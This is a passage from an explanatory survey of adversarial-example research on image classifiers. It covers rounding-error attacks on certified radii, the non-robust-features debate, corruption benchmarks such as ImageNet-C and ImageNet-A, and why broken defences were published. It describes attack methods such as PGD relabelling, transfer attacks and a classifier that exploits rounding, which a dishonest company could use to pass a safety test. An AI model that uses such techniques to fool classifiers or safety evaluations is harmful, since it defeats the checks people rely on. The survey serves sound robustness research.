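The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for adversarial examples in the gap between the true radius and the computed one. Their attack moves an image towards the decision boundary by the certified distance, then tries thousands of neighbouring values that differ only in the last digits. For one handwritten digit, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, on a scale of 0 to 255 per pixel, and a slightly smaller change, of 333.6087764918924, altered the label.

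On random linear classifiers, where the formula for the radius is exact, the attack succeeded about half the time, probably because rounding is about as likely to raise the computed radius as to lower it. Ordinary arithmetic also rounds the size of the change, and when Jin and colleagues used a strict upper limit on that size instead, the success rate fell to about 5%. For linear classifiers trained on digits, the highest success rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. Their tests on neural networks used only the size computed with ordinary arithmetic. In one test, an exact verifier wrongly certified about 16% of the adversarial examples found for an ordinary small network.

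They also report a 21% success rate against randomised smoothing, but with certificates based on only 100 noisy copies. With 10,000 copies, the rate fell to about 5%. They did not separate rounding errors from sampling errors, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the successes rounding caused.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, isolated the effect of rounding. They built a base classifier for a single pixel value x that returns class 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, with a = 210/255, and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the two sides are always equal. On a computer, they were equal for practically all the noisy copies of a but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. Smoothing certified class 1 within a radius of 1.26 around a, yet the smoothed classifier assigned class 0 to the point 0, which is 0.82 away. They extended the construction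 to a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, all of which had adversarial examples within a distance of 1.

A dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass a safety test. But Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference, on the ordinary classifiers they tested, between the usual certificates and a version that handles rounding correctly. The corrected version takes almost no extra time on images. Jin and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of possible rounding errors, to reduce the success rate of their attack on random linear classifiers to 0%. These rounding errors come from how particular programs implement the theorems, which still hold.

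### Certified and measured accuracy at the same budget

When a network is trained to be easy to certify, its proven accuracy can be close to its accuracy under attack. In RobustBench's L∞ ranking for CIFAR-10, one such network has a proven accuracy of about 32%, less than half a point below its AutoAttack score. The leading network's 73.71% comes from attacks alone, but that network is probably the more robust of the two. For it to be less robust, the attacks would have to be missing adversarial examples on more than 40% of all test images.

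The gap is smaller in L2. At a budget of about 0.5 on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network from 2020 kept 71.6% accuracy under attack, while Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% in 2022 after fine-tuning their classifier on denoised images. The figures come from different networks and neither is a current record, but they suggest that much of the gap in L∞ comes from the difficulty of proving robustness in that norm.

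*LiST* (2026) treats certified and measured accuracy as complementary, yet Hu and colleagues note that most defences still lack formal guarantees. Convenience probably explains much of this. AutoAttack runs on most networks without modification, whereas a useful certificate usually requires a special design or thousands of noisy copies of each image. The best-known rankings also use L∞, where smoothing is weakest. When a method fails to certify an image, its designers can't tell whether the network is fragile there or the proof is too loose. A successful attack gives them a misclassified image to examine.

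## Non-robust features and image corruptions: what attacks reveal about ordinary errors

Most classifiers are never attacked, but many have to process images with fog, blur or unusual camera angles. Whether an attack reveals anything about errors in those everyday conditions depends on why adversarial examples exist. A successful attack reveals much more about how a network works in general if it exploits the patterns the network uses on normal images than if it exploits an accidental flaw in one trained network.

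Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks exploit patterns of the first kind, which they call non-robust features.

### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

A feature here is any number computed from an image. With two classes, write y = 1 for a cat and y = −1 for a dog. Ilyas and colleagues define two properties of a feature f:

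useful: the average of y × f(x) is above zero

robustly useful: the average of [the minimum of y × f(x + δ) over all allowed δ] is above zero

A non-robust feature has the first property and lacks the second. It helps to predict the label until an attacker reverses it.

In the earlier example of robustness and accuracy, the average of the hundred weak features is a feature of this kind. Ordinary training favours such features when they are accurate, because it doesn't penalise them for being easy to reverse.

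### Training on images that look mislabelled

The main experiment tests whether real networks use such features:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a wrong class and use PGD to find a small change that makes the network give that label. The L2 budget is 0.5, or about 2 of the 256 brightness levels if spread evenly over the image.
3. Relabel the altered image as the wrong class. A picture of a dog might now have the label "frog", which looks like a mistake to a person.
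4. Train a new network on these images alone.
5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues made two versions of the training set. In one, they chose each wrong class at random, and in the other they always used the next class on the list, so they labeled every dog a frog. The second version is a harder test, because a network that learned from visible shapes would label the dogs in the test set as frogs and get almost everything wrong.

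They repeated the experiment on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. The table shows accuracy on normal test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so a network trained without any correctly labelled images did more than four times as well as chance, even when the visible content of its training images pointed to the wrong answer. (The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because the groups differ greatly in size.) Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the attack's changes contain patterns that also occur in real frogs, and that ordinary networks rely on these patterns although people do not notice them. Linearity can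 explain how tiny changes add up, but it gives no reason to expect that another network could learn to recognise photographs from them.

The result also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar photographs would pick up similar patterns, so a change that reverses a pattern for one network would reverse it for others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on mislabelled images made for a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

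A companion experiment tried to remove the non-robust features. For each CIFAR-10 training image, the researchers took an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of the training image. The altered image should keep only the features of the training image that the robust network uses. They then trained new networks on the altered images without using any attacks during training.

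| Training | Clean | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The third network became partly robust from its data alone, and lengthening the attack to as many as 2,500 PGD steps lowered its accuracy by no more than two points. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training images, although making the better images requires training a robust network first.

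### Replies and counterexamples

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published a set of replies to the paper, several with new experiments.

One concern was that the altered images might contain faint traces of features that people can see. When the wrong labels are random, visible shapes don't predict them, so even a slight shift towards the target class could give a new network something to learn. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this with a linear classifier that used only provably robust features. The classifier scored 23.5% on the normal CIFAR-10 test set after training on the randomly labelled images, but only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the images labelled with the next class. The 43.7% that the main experiment reached with next-class labels is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% it reached with random labels.

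Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the experiment works without any attack. He trained a network briefly, until it was 63.1% accurate on the test set, and ran it on the 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it misclassified and labelled them with its incorrect predictions. A new network trained on those unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace explained this as distillation, because the incorrect labels come from a trained network and carry some of what that network learned. In another case, a network learned to classify handwritten digits with 91% accuracy from pictures of clothing that another network had labelled as digits.

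Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that this was their own hypothesis in different words. Their experiments worked across different network designs, so the new network could not simply have copied the old one's weights. It must have learned the same features, and those features must be useful on normal images, or the new network would have scored badly.

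The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for changes that would fool one network while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still gave the correct label:

minimise loss(attacked network, wrong class) + average loss(ten other networks, correct class)

The second term removes patterns that the networks share, leaving only those specific to the attacked network. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, using the next class as the label. The table gives his results at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

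| Measure | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it was made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on the altered images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Share of test images that this network labels as the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new adversarial examples almost always fooled the network they were designed for, but they rarely fooled others. A new network trained on them learned nothing useful from the perturbations. It learned from the visible shapes instead and labelled most dogs as frogs.

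Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns in the data. Each image was all black or all white, with a little noise, and 10% of the images had the wrong label. A simple classifier can resist very large changes to these images. But when he trained a deep network until it fitted almost all the training labels, including the wrong ones, changes about a ninetieth as large fooled it on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the weakness came from overfitting.

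Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They saw the lack of transfer as further evidence that transfer depends on shared features. Nakkiran's examples also count against an explanation based purely on distillation. A trained network supplied their labels too, yet a new network trained on them gained almost none of the first network's ability to classify images.

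Both sides' experiments can be right, because a network can have both kinds of weakness and the attack method determines which one the experiment reveals. But the original effect varies in strength. Even with ordinary PGD, the network in Nakkiran's L∞ test followed the visible shapes more often than the hidden patterns (40.4% vs. 23.7%). A successful PGD attack is therefore evidence that a network uses fragile patterns on normal images, and the evidence is stronger if the same examples also fool other networks.

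Researchers still disagree about how useful these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether they are real features at all. Torp, Smith and Breuer used them to protect privacy in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (July 2026). Some attacks reconstruct the faces used to train a face-recognition network. Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training to make a network rely on non-robust features, which look meaningless to people. The attacks' success rate fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the network became more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

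### Robust networks and human categories

If adversarial training discourages fragile patterns, robust networks might categorise images more as people do, and some evidence supports this. Reznik and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Golan and colleagues used images designed to make an ordinary network and a robust one disagree. People tended to agree with the robust network. Images designed to control the output of robust networks also affect human judgments.

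Reznik and colleagues set up a stricter test by making robust networks disagree with one another. They used four robust ImageNet classifiers, two of them convolutional networks and two transformers. For each pair, they searched for an image that one network confidently put in class A and the other in class B:

minimise −log P₁(A | x) − log P₂(B | x)

Searching pixel by pixel often produces patterns that people can't recognise. The researchers instead adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, a program trained to generate ImageNet-like pictures, to produce images with object-like forms. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. It produced 1,008 images from eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship. Sixty people took part, with ten judging each image. They chose between the two labels and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

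On images designed to make two networks disagree, each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Part of this gap follows from the design, because the two networks always gave opposite answers. Every human choice therefore matched exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks had to be about 50%. A single network could still have matched people much more often. In simulations, a network whose categories matched people's would have agreed with them at least 85.5% of the time. Agreement stayed near 50% even on images that all ten people labelled the same way.

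A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks that scored higher under PGD attack did not agree with people significantly more often.

These results are consistent with the networks' robustness scores. Adversarial training keeps the label stable within a small distance of each training photograph, but these images were not confined to those regions. The training does not directly determine where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" lies farther away. The results cover only networks trained against L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. Reznik and colleagues note that people may also have individual blind spots, which are hard to find because nobody can run this kind of search on a person.

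### ImageNet-C: fifteen kinds of damage

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test whose image corruptions are not adapted to the network. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, including snow, frost, fog, several kinds of noise and blur, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of every image.

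Unlike robust accuracy, which depends on the worst allowed change, the ImageNet-C score is an average over conditions. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet:

corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates)

The mean of the 15 corruption errors is the network's main score. A relative version first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images from its error rate on corrupted ones, so it measures how much worse a network gets when the images are corrupted. Suppose AlexNet's error rate rises from 40% to 80% under some corruption, and a newer network's rises from 20% to 64%. The newer network's corruption error is 64 ÷ 80, or 80%, because it makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on the corrupted images. Its relative error is 44 ÷ 40, or 110%, because its error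 rate rose by more.

ResNet-50 showed the same pattern in the real test.

| Network | Clean error | Mean corruption error | Relative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, almost all the improvement on corrupted images came from better accuracy in general. But DenseNet-121 did better than ResNet-50 on corrupted images even though it made more errors on clean ones.

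Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, because the test is meant to measure how a network handles corruptions it has not seen before. Networks tuned to one type of blur often fail on another. But a camera in fog takes many foggy pictures in a row, and its software could adapt to them. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who say that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications for this reason.

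A second test, ImageNet-P, measures whether a model's label stays the same as an image changes gradually. When a picture grew or shrank slightly with each frame, a ResNet-18 changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

### ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because they fool a network

Computer-generated snow may differ from real snow, so Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected unaltered photographs that networks misclassify. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. They discarded a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how many pictures could share the same misclassification, and selected clear pictures of a single object by hand.

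For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 pictures. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions left 1,452, from which the researchers chose 80. The full set has 7,500 pictures and is scored by ordinary accuracy. The researchers estimate that people get about 90% right.

Like an attack, this procedure searches for failures, but it selects existing photographs instead of altering them. The score therefore doesn't measure how often a network fails in normal use. At most 11% of the dragonfly pictures passed the first filter, and some of those may not have shown a dragonfly clearly. A ResNet-50's low score is also partly a result of the filtering, so the results for other designs are more informative. DenseNet-121, which had no role in the filtering, scored about 2%.

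| Network and training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50, also trained on images restyled as art | 2.30% |
| ResNet-50, best way of altering training images | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million images | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 with a newer type of layer | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer | 28.2% |

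Training on restyled images lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%, but it raised accuracy on these photographs by only 0.13 points. Improvements on synthetic corruptions may therefore not carry over to difficult natural images. Changing the network's architecture helped more than any of the training methods.

These networks are now obsolete. Reznik and colleagues cite 2024 work by Jaini and colleagues in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators came close to human accuracy on images unlike their training data.

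### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Random noise is the image corruption most closely linked to attacks. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by Ford and colleagues that a classifier's robustness to attack is directly connected to its robustness to noise of a suitable size.

The connection between errors in noise and adversarial examples is simplest when the decision boundary is flat, because the radius formula from randomised smoothing then gives the exact distance to it. Suppose noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors on 1% of the noisy copies of a 224 by 224 colour photograph. The boundary is an L2 distance of 0.23 from the original photograph, while the noise has an L2 size of about 39. Reducing the error rate to one in a million moves the boundary only to 0.48. A network that is nearly perfect in noise can still have adversarial examples very close to the original image,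 and no separate flaw is needed to explain them. Ilyas and colleagues object that this leaves the errors in noise unexplained. They expect noise to disrupt non-robust features more than robust ones, which would give both problems a common cause.

Adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers later broke, provides some evidence that robustness to attacks is linked to robustness to corruptions other than noise. On a small version of ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a network trained with it changed its label 41% less often, with improvements across noise, blur, weather and digital changes. A tester who looked only at the strongest attack would have dismissed a method that made the network much steadier on ordinary images.

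Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine patterns, which helps against noise, but it can also make them more sensitive to changes spread smoothly over the whole picture. In one case, it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. On ImageNet-A, the adversarially trained network did no better than the ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues agreed with critics that small norm-bounded changes are only a tiny part of what a network should withstand.

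An attack is a good test of sensitivity to slight changes, including some that occur without an attacker, but a poor guide to errors caused by weather, background or viewpoint. Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks associate snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. When they ran classifiers on different frames of a swimming alligator, the labels included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". The differences between such frames are far larger than 8/255 per pixel, so a network could withstand every attack within that limit and still make these mistakes.

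## Why attacks were believed sooner than defences

Most claims to have broken an image classifier have been correct, while most claims to have protected one have been weakened or refuted when someone else tested them. The table takes one central claim from each of nine cases.

| Case | Claim | First evidence | Who re-tested it | How long it stood | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Invisible changes make deep networks mislabel photographs | Altered photographs | Goodfellow and colleagues | Since 2013 | The examples, but not the idea that they lie in scattered pockets |
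| Defensive distillation | An attack on digits succeeds 0.45% of the time, down from 95.89% | One existing attack | Carlini and Wagner | Eight months | Almost nothing |
| Physical objects | Moving cameras make altered signs harmless | Printed signs, photographed and filmed | Lu and colleagues themselves, among others | About five months | Patterns that work from many distances are large and visible |
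| Adversarial training | 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | PGD, transfer attacks and an open challenge | At least three teams | Since 2017 | 44.0% |
| ICLR 2018 | Nine defences resist white-box attacks | The designers' own tests | Athalye and colleagues | A few months | Two defences, and part of a third |
| Re-tests of 2020 | Thirteen different ideas give robustness | Adaptive attacks, in ten of the papers | Tramèr and colleagues | Up to about two years | Mostly what adversarial training had added |
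| AutoAttack | The published scores of 49 models | Each team's choice of attack | Croce and Hein | Until 2020 | 36 scores, to within ten points |
| Randomised smoothing | No L2 change within a radius alters the label | A proof and 100,000 noisy votes per image | Three teams | Since 2019 | The theorem, though some programs mishandled rounding |
| Non-robust features | Attacks exploit patterns that help on ordinary images | Networks trained on relabelled images | Nakkiran, Goh and Wallace | Narrowed within a year | True of some adversarial examples and not others |

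Only the top row of the table lists a claim to have found failures, and nobody has had to withdraw it. Of the claims of protection, those for adversarial training and randomised smoothing have lasted. These are famous cases, so they can't show how often defences fail. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most defence papers were soon shown to be wrong, though several members of that group had done much of the refuting themselves.

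Reviewers believed the defences at first. All 22 defences in the ICLR 2018 and 2020 rows had passed review at leading conferences. But belief in them rarely lasted, while belief in the attacks usually did.

### One failure against none

Anyone who has the model and the altered image can check an attack in a single run. A defence is harder to verify because its designers must show that no attack within the budget works, and they can only ever try some of them. Carlini and colleagues call this a "negative goal".

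A failed attack can be weak evidence that a defence works. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five new defences works and that an attack breaks 30% of the rest. If the attack fails, the chance that the defence works rises from 20% to only 26%. If the attack could break 90% of the bad defences, its failure would raise the chance to 71%. The failure of a second, independent attack of the same strength would raise it to 96%, but a near copy of the first attack would add almost nothing. By contrast, a single successful attack proves that the defence can fail, even if that attack rarely works on other defences.

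Researchers came to trust adversarial training without a proof, mostly because different kinds of attack failed to lower the accuracy of networks trained this way by much. Some of these attacks used gradients, some did not, and some were transferred from other networks. Ensemble diversity had also been tested against many attacks, but several were almost the same, so those tests gave less reason to trust it.

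A certificate can support the claim that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image. Randomised smoothing provides such a certificate, which a computer can check for each image. For most other defences, the only evidence was that attacks had failed.

The contrast is also less sharp than it sounds, because defence papers usually report a percentage. One new adversarial example among 10,000 test images would lower a score of 50% to 49.99%, and nobody would call the defence broken. Attack papers also make general claims, such as that a defence adds no protection, and these require at least that the attacker attacked the right program. An attack on stochastic activation pruning targeted the wrong one, and more than two years passed before anyone published a correction.

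### Moving second

A published defence is a fixed target that attackers can study for as long as they like. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why it matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If an attack procedure ignores the defender's model, it always draws its images from the same distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train a new model or a detector on them. If the procedure depends on the model's parameters, the images change whenever the model does, and the detector has no fixed distribution to learn.

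That explanation fits the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke, some of which worked only against attackers who didn't know about them. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules about whether the attacker or the defender moves first might have prevented the cycle of new detectors and new attacks.

Moving second helps an attacker only if the defence still has weaknesses to find, so this advantage accounts less well for adversarial training. Attackers have had Mądry and colleagues' networks since 2017, yet they have lowered the networks' measured accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by less than two percentage points. A valid robustness certificate also holds against any later attack within its stated bound.

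Outside research, defenders can sometimes respond after an attack. The owner of a spam filter, for example, can retrain it after each new trick. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work that separates reactive defences, which adapt to current attacks, from proactive ones, which must anticipate new attacks. Defences in image research are generally presented as proactive, so they face a stricter test than many working products do.

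### Authors, reviewers and rewards

Before the 2020 re-tests, Carlini expected to find that defences had "undeniably" improved. He later wrote an essay giving three reasons why broken defences were still getting published.

One reason is that testing a defence properly is hard, especially for people who come from machine learning and haven't learned to think like an attacker. Expert reviewers are also scarce. The latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received between 50 and 100 papers on defences. If, for illustration, half of all reviewers could recognise a bad test and each paper had three reviewers, one paper in eight would have no reviewer who could, or about nine out of 75 submissions.

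Finally, authors have little to gain from breaking their own defences. Someone who has spent six months on a defence and then defeats it has a negative result, which conferences rarely accept. Carlini argues that strong attacks take time to develop, and that researchers struggle to find that time when nobody demands them. He doesn't accuse anyone of testing badly on purpose.

He also blames reviewers for expecting too much. He says they tend to reject a defence that claims protection only against a limited attacker, which pushes researchers to claim protection against all attackers. He would rather see small, correct results than "groundbreaking" ones that are wrong.

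This account comes from one person, who is known for breaking defences, and includes no data on reviewers. The re-tests also suggest that motive was only part of the problem. Ten of the thirteen teams had tried an adaptive attack and still overestimated their defences, so lack of skill may have mattered more than lack of effort. Mądry and colleagues worked under the same incentives, but they tested their networks hard and came close to estimating their robustness correctly.

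Incentives can affect how researchers describe their results, though not whether a theorem is true. Even the paper on smoothing with a diffusion denoiser, whose first author was Carlini, claimed slightly more than its table supported.

Attackers have the opposite incentive, since they can publish a broken defence as a result. The paper attacking the ICLR 2018 defences won a best paper award. This incentive could tempt attackers to announce breaks too early, but a false break is fairly easy to expose if they release the altered images and the code.

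### Whether robust classification is harder

Defences might also fail because defending is harder than attacking, or even impossible. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used geometry to look for limits that apply to every classifier.

Their simplest result concerns data on the surface of a sphere with radius 1 in n dimensions. Take any class whose label covers at most half of the surface. The share of its points that are either misclassified or within a distance ε of a wrong label is at least:

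1 − V × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

V is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the sphere. The proof starts from the region with any other label, which covers at least half of the surface. Extending such a region by ε in every direction makes it at least as large as a half-sphere extended by the same distance. A half-sphere extended by 0.1 covers 55% of the surface in three dimensions and at least 99.6% in 1,000 dimensions, which leaves almost no safe points.

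The density V matters as much as the dimension. In 1,000 dimensions with ε = 0.1, the formula gives 99.6% if V is 1. If V is 1,000, the result is negative and guarantees nothing, so a class that occupies a small, dense region can be safe.

Images lie in a cube, since each pixel value is between 0 and 1. For L2 changes, the corresponding bound is:

1 − U × exp(−2πε²) ÷ (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class within the cube and is always at least 1. The same formula applies to L∞ but is too weak to be useful there. At ε = 8/255, the budget that most rankings use, it subtracts at least 5 from 1 and so gives no information.

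Even in L2, the bound is hard to apply to photographs, because nobody knows the true value of U for them. At ε = 10, the size Shafahi and colleagues used to illustrate an attack, the bound becomes informative if U is below about 10²⁷⁴. But if a class of 224 by 224 colour images used only half the range of every pixel value, U would be at least 2¹⁵⁰˒⁵²⁸, or about 10⁴⁵˒³¹³.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether high dimension itself makes classifiers easy to fool. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. Ordinary networks became easier to fool, but the researchers proved that the limit for the best possible classifier doesn't get worse. Doubling the width and height doubles both the L2 change needed and the L2 size of the image. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many values as CIFAR-10 images, yet networks for CIFAR-10 were much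 easier to fool, even after adversarial training. The researchers attributed this to the greater complexity of photographs. They called their title question, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

Human vision is evidence against the pessimistic reading. The theorems apply to any rule for labelling images, including a person's. If people still recognise a school bus after the changes that made AlexNet label it an ostrich, geometry alone doesn't make mistakes unavoidable for changes of that size. Carlini and colleagues take the gap as a sign that people and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways.

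The evidence that people are robust comes largely from images designed to fool machines. For people, these images are transfer attacks rather than white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that people who see an image only briefly appear to be vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 45.8% to 73.71% since 2017, so the early networks had not reached a fundamental limit. Certificates also prove that some images have no adversarial example within a useful distance. The difficulty of the task is a good reason to doubt a new defence, but it doesn't help anyone tell a sound defence from a broken one.

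### How far to trust an attack

The case for trusting attacks applies to the adversarial examples they produce. Many attack papers also claim to beat earlier attacks, and there is much less reason to trust that claim.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. They used five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, and allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For every image, they recorded the smallest harmful change that any attack found. They then scored each attack by how close it came to those best results:

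optimality = (A − area under this attack's curve) ÷ (A − area under the best curve)

The curves plot accuracy against the size of the change, up to the size at which the best results bring accuracy to zero. A is the area under the curve if the attack never worked. If A is 8 and the areas under the best curve and an attack's curve are 3 and 5, the attack scores (8 − 5) ÷ (8 − 3), or 60%.

The same attack could score very differently depending on who had programmed it. The table shows three comparisons for Auto-PGD.

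| Test | Inventors' code | Other library |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 90.9% | 26% (ART) |
| ImageNet, L2 | 36.2% | 95.9% (AdvLib) |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 39.1% | 97% (AdvLib) |

The ART version made five random starts for each image instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller changes. On ImageNet, the inventors' code used cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib used the DLR loss. Cinà and colleagues used each implementation's default settings, except that they changed the number of steps in most versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack to fit the limit on passes. A skilled tester could therefore have avoided some of these differences. Others were bugs, such as a version of DeepFool that crashed on certain labels and a boundary attack that fooled the CIFAR-10 models on only 38% to 43% of images under three norms, even with no limit on the size of the change.

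No attack averaged 100% optimality, and there may be smaller changes that no attack found. The top L0 attack, σ-zero, shares several authors with the benchmark, although its lead was large (98.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.3% for the next attack).

Claims about transfer have similar problems. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. For most attacks that accept any wrong label, the study made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50, with changes of up to 16/255, and tested them on eight ordinary networks and five defences. The table shows how often five gradient-based attacks caused an error.

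| Attack | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained network | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 7.5% | 39.7% | 27.7% |
| VMI-FGSM | 31.9% | 41.9% | 52.7% |
| AI-FGTM | 13.2% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| AdaMSI-FGM | 15.1% | 40.6% | 39.9% |
| MEF | 68.4% | 47.6% | 77.5% |

AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM are newer than VMI-FGSM but did worse. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to unfair comparisons. Some papers left out strong earlier attacks, or compared an input-transformation method with gradient methods, which are often weaker. Others tested images without first saving them in an ordinary file format, which would have rounded the pixel values. Newer attacks often compute gradients for many copies of each image, and Wang and colleagues ask authors to report how much computation this takes.

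MEF did far better than the older methods, so there has been real progress as well. The averages slightly overstate every attack's success because they include the ResNet-50 itself. The improvement made little difference against the adversarially trained network, whose error rate rose by about eight points from the weakest attack in the table to the strongest, while the vision transformer's rose by about 61. Some of the adversarially trained network's errors would probably have occurred on unaltered images too.

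A weak or badly programmed attack rarely produces a false adversarial example, because anyone can check whether the model mislabelled the image. But it makes the defence under test look stronger than it is. Poor attacks have therefore damaged the credibility of defences more than that of attacks.

### Attackers with easier options

Even a correct attack may be irrelevant to security. Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that defence papers mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any particular threat. They listed five limits that a real attacker might face:

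- The altered input must look identical to a given original.
- It may look different but must keep the original's content.
- It can be any input that wouldn't make a person suspicious.
- It can be any input that carries a certain content, such as malware that still works.
- There is no limit at all.

Research on small-norm perturbations mostly assumes that an attacker's changes must be invisible, but convincing examples of attackers under that restriction are hard to find. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that recognises the broadcast. The streamer doesn't need to make invisible changes, because the viewers want the stream to work and will put up with cropping or a wide border. People already alter streams in these ways, and some film a television screen.

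Carlini and colleagues make a similar concession in a footnote, doubting that many real attackers have a financial reason to make self-driving cars crash. They still defend small-norm attacks as a test of the worst case, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are reasons other than security to study adversarial examples. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers.

The argument for testing with tiny changes is strongest where an attacker can edit the pixels directly, because a filter that fails under such changes is unsafe even if it withstands other attacks. The argument is weaker for road signs, because a camera may destroy a tiny change before it reaches the classifier. In the tests on commercial cars, even attacks designed for physical signs failed in 28 of 30 combinations. A small-norm score can show that a network is brittle, but does not show that anyone could exploit that weakness on the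 road.

### From wrong labels to harmful answers

In 2025 Biggio judged that the field had made little progress in twenty years, but he was more hopeful about problems with few inputs and tightly limited attackers. One of his examples was a web firewall that blocks malicious database commands. Training it for robustness raised its detection of adversarial commands from 40% to more than 90%. He considered the security of language models harder to evaluate than that of image classifiers, because nobody has clearly defined what a secure language model would be.

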